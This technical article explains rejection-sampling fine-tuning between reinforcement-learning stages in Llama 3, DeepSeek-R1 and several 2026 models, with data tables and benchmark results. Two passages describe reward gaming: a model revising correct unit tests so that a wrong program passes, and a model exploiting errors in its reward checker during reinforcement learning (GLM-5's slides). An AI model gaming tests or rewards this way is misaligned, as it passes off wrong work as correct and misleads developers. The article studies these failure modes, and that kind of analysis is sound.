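Developers of released language models usually use rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one of several training stages. In recent models, reinforcement learning often comes both before and after it. Most of what is known about these stages comes from technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models seldom disclose such details.

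### Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, it sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and used a learned reward model to pick one. It then fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the chosen responses and other data, and continued with DPO. Meta calls the selection step rejection sampling, but it checks correctness only in separate pipelines for code and mathematics.

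The code pipeline was a response to a failed experiment. Llama 3's 8B and 70B versions improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger model, but the 405B version, the largest, gained nothing from its own data and could even get worse. This fits the earlier calculation that a model has, on average, nothing to learn from its own unfiltered samples. Meta then added checks:

1. The model writes a programming problem based on a random piece of existing code.
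2. It writes a solution and explains its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter look for errors without running the program.
4. The model writes unit tests, which run together with the solution in an isolated container.
5. If any check fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again. After a failed test, it can change either the solution or the test.

Only dialogues that passed every check entered the training data, about a million in total. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after revision, so the pipeline recovered examples that ordinary RFT would discard. However, letting the model revise the tests weakens the filter, because a wrong program can pass if the model changes a correct test to fit it. Meta acknowledges that the checks only approximate correctness.

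For mathematics, Meta had Llama 3 generate a varying number of solutions per problem and kept those with the right answer. Meta then used Llama 3 to check whether each solution was valid, and used outcome and stepwise reward models to remove solutions with wrong intermediate steps. For harder problems, Meta generated solutions with a tree search guided by a stepwise reward model. Combined filters of this kind brought only small gains in the experiments described earlier, and Meta does not report how much each part of its filter added.

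### One batch through DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the clearest documentation of how to train such a model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and first trained it with reinforcement learning alone. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and used R1-Zero to produce the first training data for a new model.

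1. R1-Zero writes several solutions to each of thousands of problems at a temperature of 1.0. A filter keeps readable solutions with correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, rewrites them more clearly. DeepSeek fine-tunes the base model on the result.
2. The fine-tuned model goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward depends on correct answers and on how consistently the model uses one language.
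3. The resulting checkpoint writes several solutions to each problem in a larger collection.
4. A filter keeps only correct solutions. Rules check some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 judges others by comparing them with the reference. DeepSeek also removes reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
5. About 600,000 solutions remain. DeepSeek adds about 200,000 other examples, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
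6. DeepSeek fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on this data for two or three passes.
7. The new model goes through 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning and becomes DeepSeek-R1.

The fine-tuning data in step 6 had the following composition. The last column multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
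| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

Mathematics and code make up 75 percent of the examples but 92 percent of the tokens. If the loss weights every token equally, the average general example has much less influence than the average mathematics or code example.

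DeepSeek doesn't report how many problems it used in step 3 or how many solutions it sampled for each, so the share that passed the filter is unknown. Producing the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for training R1.

One of the published mathematics examples defines $S_n$ as the minimum of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

over positive numbers $a_k$ that add up to 17, and asks which $n$ makes $S_n$ a whole number. The model uses calculus to get $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. It remarks that this seems too simple, rechecks its steps, and then factors 289 to find $n=12$. An answer check would compare only the 12 with the reference. The model never shows that the point it found is a minimum. It is one, but strict annotators might still count the omission as a neglected precondition.

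For code, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The sites' own tests were not public, so an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek removed tests that gave wrong results on correct submissions and selected tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. This is a stronger safeguard than checking a model's tests only against its own programs, because the submissions provide independent evidence about the tests.

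DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, so any false positives in the data went into their training too. These are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models that appear in several of the experiments above.

### Reports from 2026

Tencent used a similar sequence for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a July 2026 model that works with images and text and is meant for robots and other physical agents. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four solutions to each query. The first part of the filter was the same reward that Tencent had used in reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks allow partly correct answers, so each type of task has its own pass mark. When the model has to point at something in an image, for example, the reward for a point at distance $d$ from the right place is

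$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d}{200}\right).$$

A point 50 units away scores 0.75 and passes if the threshold is 0.75 or lower. A language model then rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. Tencent also favoured queries on which the samples agreed.

About a million solutions remained, which must have come from at least 250,000 queries. Tencent fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on them, together with examples that contain only answers. It then trained two copies of the new model with reinforcement learning, one on tasks with graded rewards and one on tasks with mostly pass/fail rewards, and merged their parameters into the final model.

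*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a version of the method that samples from several models. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, code and other subjects, the developers used reinforcement learning to train expert models in separate domains. The experts generated solutions to prompts like those in the earlier fine-tuning data, and rejection sampling removed solutions that mixed languages or contained needlessly long reasoning. The developers then fine-tuned a single student model on the remaining solutions, starting from a checkpoint from before the supervised fine-tuning, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

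*MintAct* (2026) also trained one expert per domain, for an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Each expert attempted each task once, except in visual tool use, where the developers collected four attempts per task because one did not produce enough successes. A vision-language model judged which attempts had succeeded, leaving about 37,800 trajectories for phones, 21,000 for desktop computers, 7,000 for websites and 24,000 for visual tool use. The developers gave each domain a quarter of the training mix, so an average website trajectory counted about five times as much as one for phones. Unlike DeepSeek and Tencent, they continued training from the fine-tuned model they already had.

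Other developers use the method for only part of the training data. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful solutions from early reinforcement-learning runs to the supervised fine-tuning data. *GLM-5* (2026) describes turning the reinforcement-learning rewards for slide generation into a filter that checks, among other things, whether the code for each page is valid and compiles. Some of the remaining presentations had defects on only a few pages. The developers handled these defects by masking instead of discarding the whole presentation, much as Slinko and colleagues treated harmful steps in software tasks.

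*Marathoner* (2026) describes a distillation stage that used unit tests as the filter. Kimi K3, a stronger model than the one being trained, attempted 53,000 tasks using three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The filter kept only trajectories whose results passed every test, which left 14,159, 13,583 and 13,078 respectively. The developers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on all 40,820 for five passes. The filter kept 77 percent of trajectories if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task, but only 26 percent if it attempted every task with all three programs.

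### Why the stage comes between rounds of reinforcement learning

One purpose of fine-tuning a fresh model on filtered solutions from reinforcement learning is to keep the useful solutions without the training's other effects on the model. Tencent's developers write that the solutions from the reinforcement-learning run mix correct and spurious reasoning and cover a narrow range. Continuing to fine-tune the same model would carry this narrowness into the next stage. A fresh model learns only from the solutions that pass the filter, and it can learn other tasks from the same dataset. Singh and colleagues also found it better to go back to the original model. When there are several expert models, fine-tuning also combines their skills in one model.

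The filter can also enforce requirements that a reward for correct answers doesn't cover, such as writing in one language and keeping the reasoning readable. In a test on its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, DeepSeek added language consistency to the reward. The model stayed in one language and did about as well in mathematics, but slightly worse in code. Filtering for readability after sampling doesn't change the reward, but it could discard some of the best reasoning.

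A third reason is that the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a stronger model. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled answer fails, so a higher pass rate on hard problems makes more of them useful for training. *Step 3.5 Flash* also reports that this stage made the later reinforcement learning easier.

Rejection sampling is also practical when checks are slow, because developers can run them on a fixed batch of samples at any pace. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests took too long, and it proposed rejection sampling as one solution for later versions.

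After many steps of reinforcement learning, the sampler may have learned to exploit errors in the checker, a risk that a single round of ordinary RFT doesn't have. If developers then use the same reward as the filter, solutions that exploit those errors will pass again. *GLM-5* shows that the risk is real for slides, with examples of the model exploiting its reward during reinforcement learning. A separate check, such as Tencent's review of the reasoning, could catch some of these solutions. DeepSeek's use of DeepSeek-V3 as a judge is less exposed because the sampler had not trained against that judge. The first round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems used only rule-based checks.

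### Evidence on the effect of the filter

DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate models, so readers can compare the sampler from step 3 with the fresh model from step 6.

| Benchmark | Sampler, after first reinforcement learning | Fresh model, after fine-tuning | Final model, after second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
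| LiveCodeBench | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |

The fresh model had no reinforcement learning, but it did about as well as the sampler in mathematics and competitive programming. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning. It shows little about how much the filter helped, because DeepSeek did not train another copy on unfiltered solutions. The largest gains, in code editing and general requests, probably came from the added data, as DeepSeek suggests.

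Making the reasoning readable may also have reduced accuracy. R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning, scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, compared with 78.8 percent for the final model. The drop first appeared after the small fine-tuning stage in step 1, and the reinforcement learning that followed only partly reversed it. DeepSeek attributes a similar drop on AIME to the limited size of the dataset used in step 1.

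Meta's report on Llama 3 comes closest to testing a filter. Many requests about code, such as those for pseudo-code, cannot be checked by running a program, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each response one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only responses that earned both. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Performance recovered after Meta revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they met both criteria. The report gives no scores for this comparison, but its explanation is consistent with the distillation experiments, in which strict filters also removed hard problems.

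The other results mostly compare finished models. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 averaged 65.6 percent on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 percent for a smaller model from the previous generation, but Tencent had also changed the underlying language model and the training data. The MintAct developers report that their rejection-sampling stage improved performance in every domain. This comparison is closer because they continued training the same model, but the gain includes the effect of learning from the experts. Measuring how much of the gain came from the filter would require a second model trained on an equal number of unfiltered trajectories for the same tasks.
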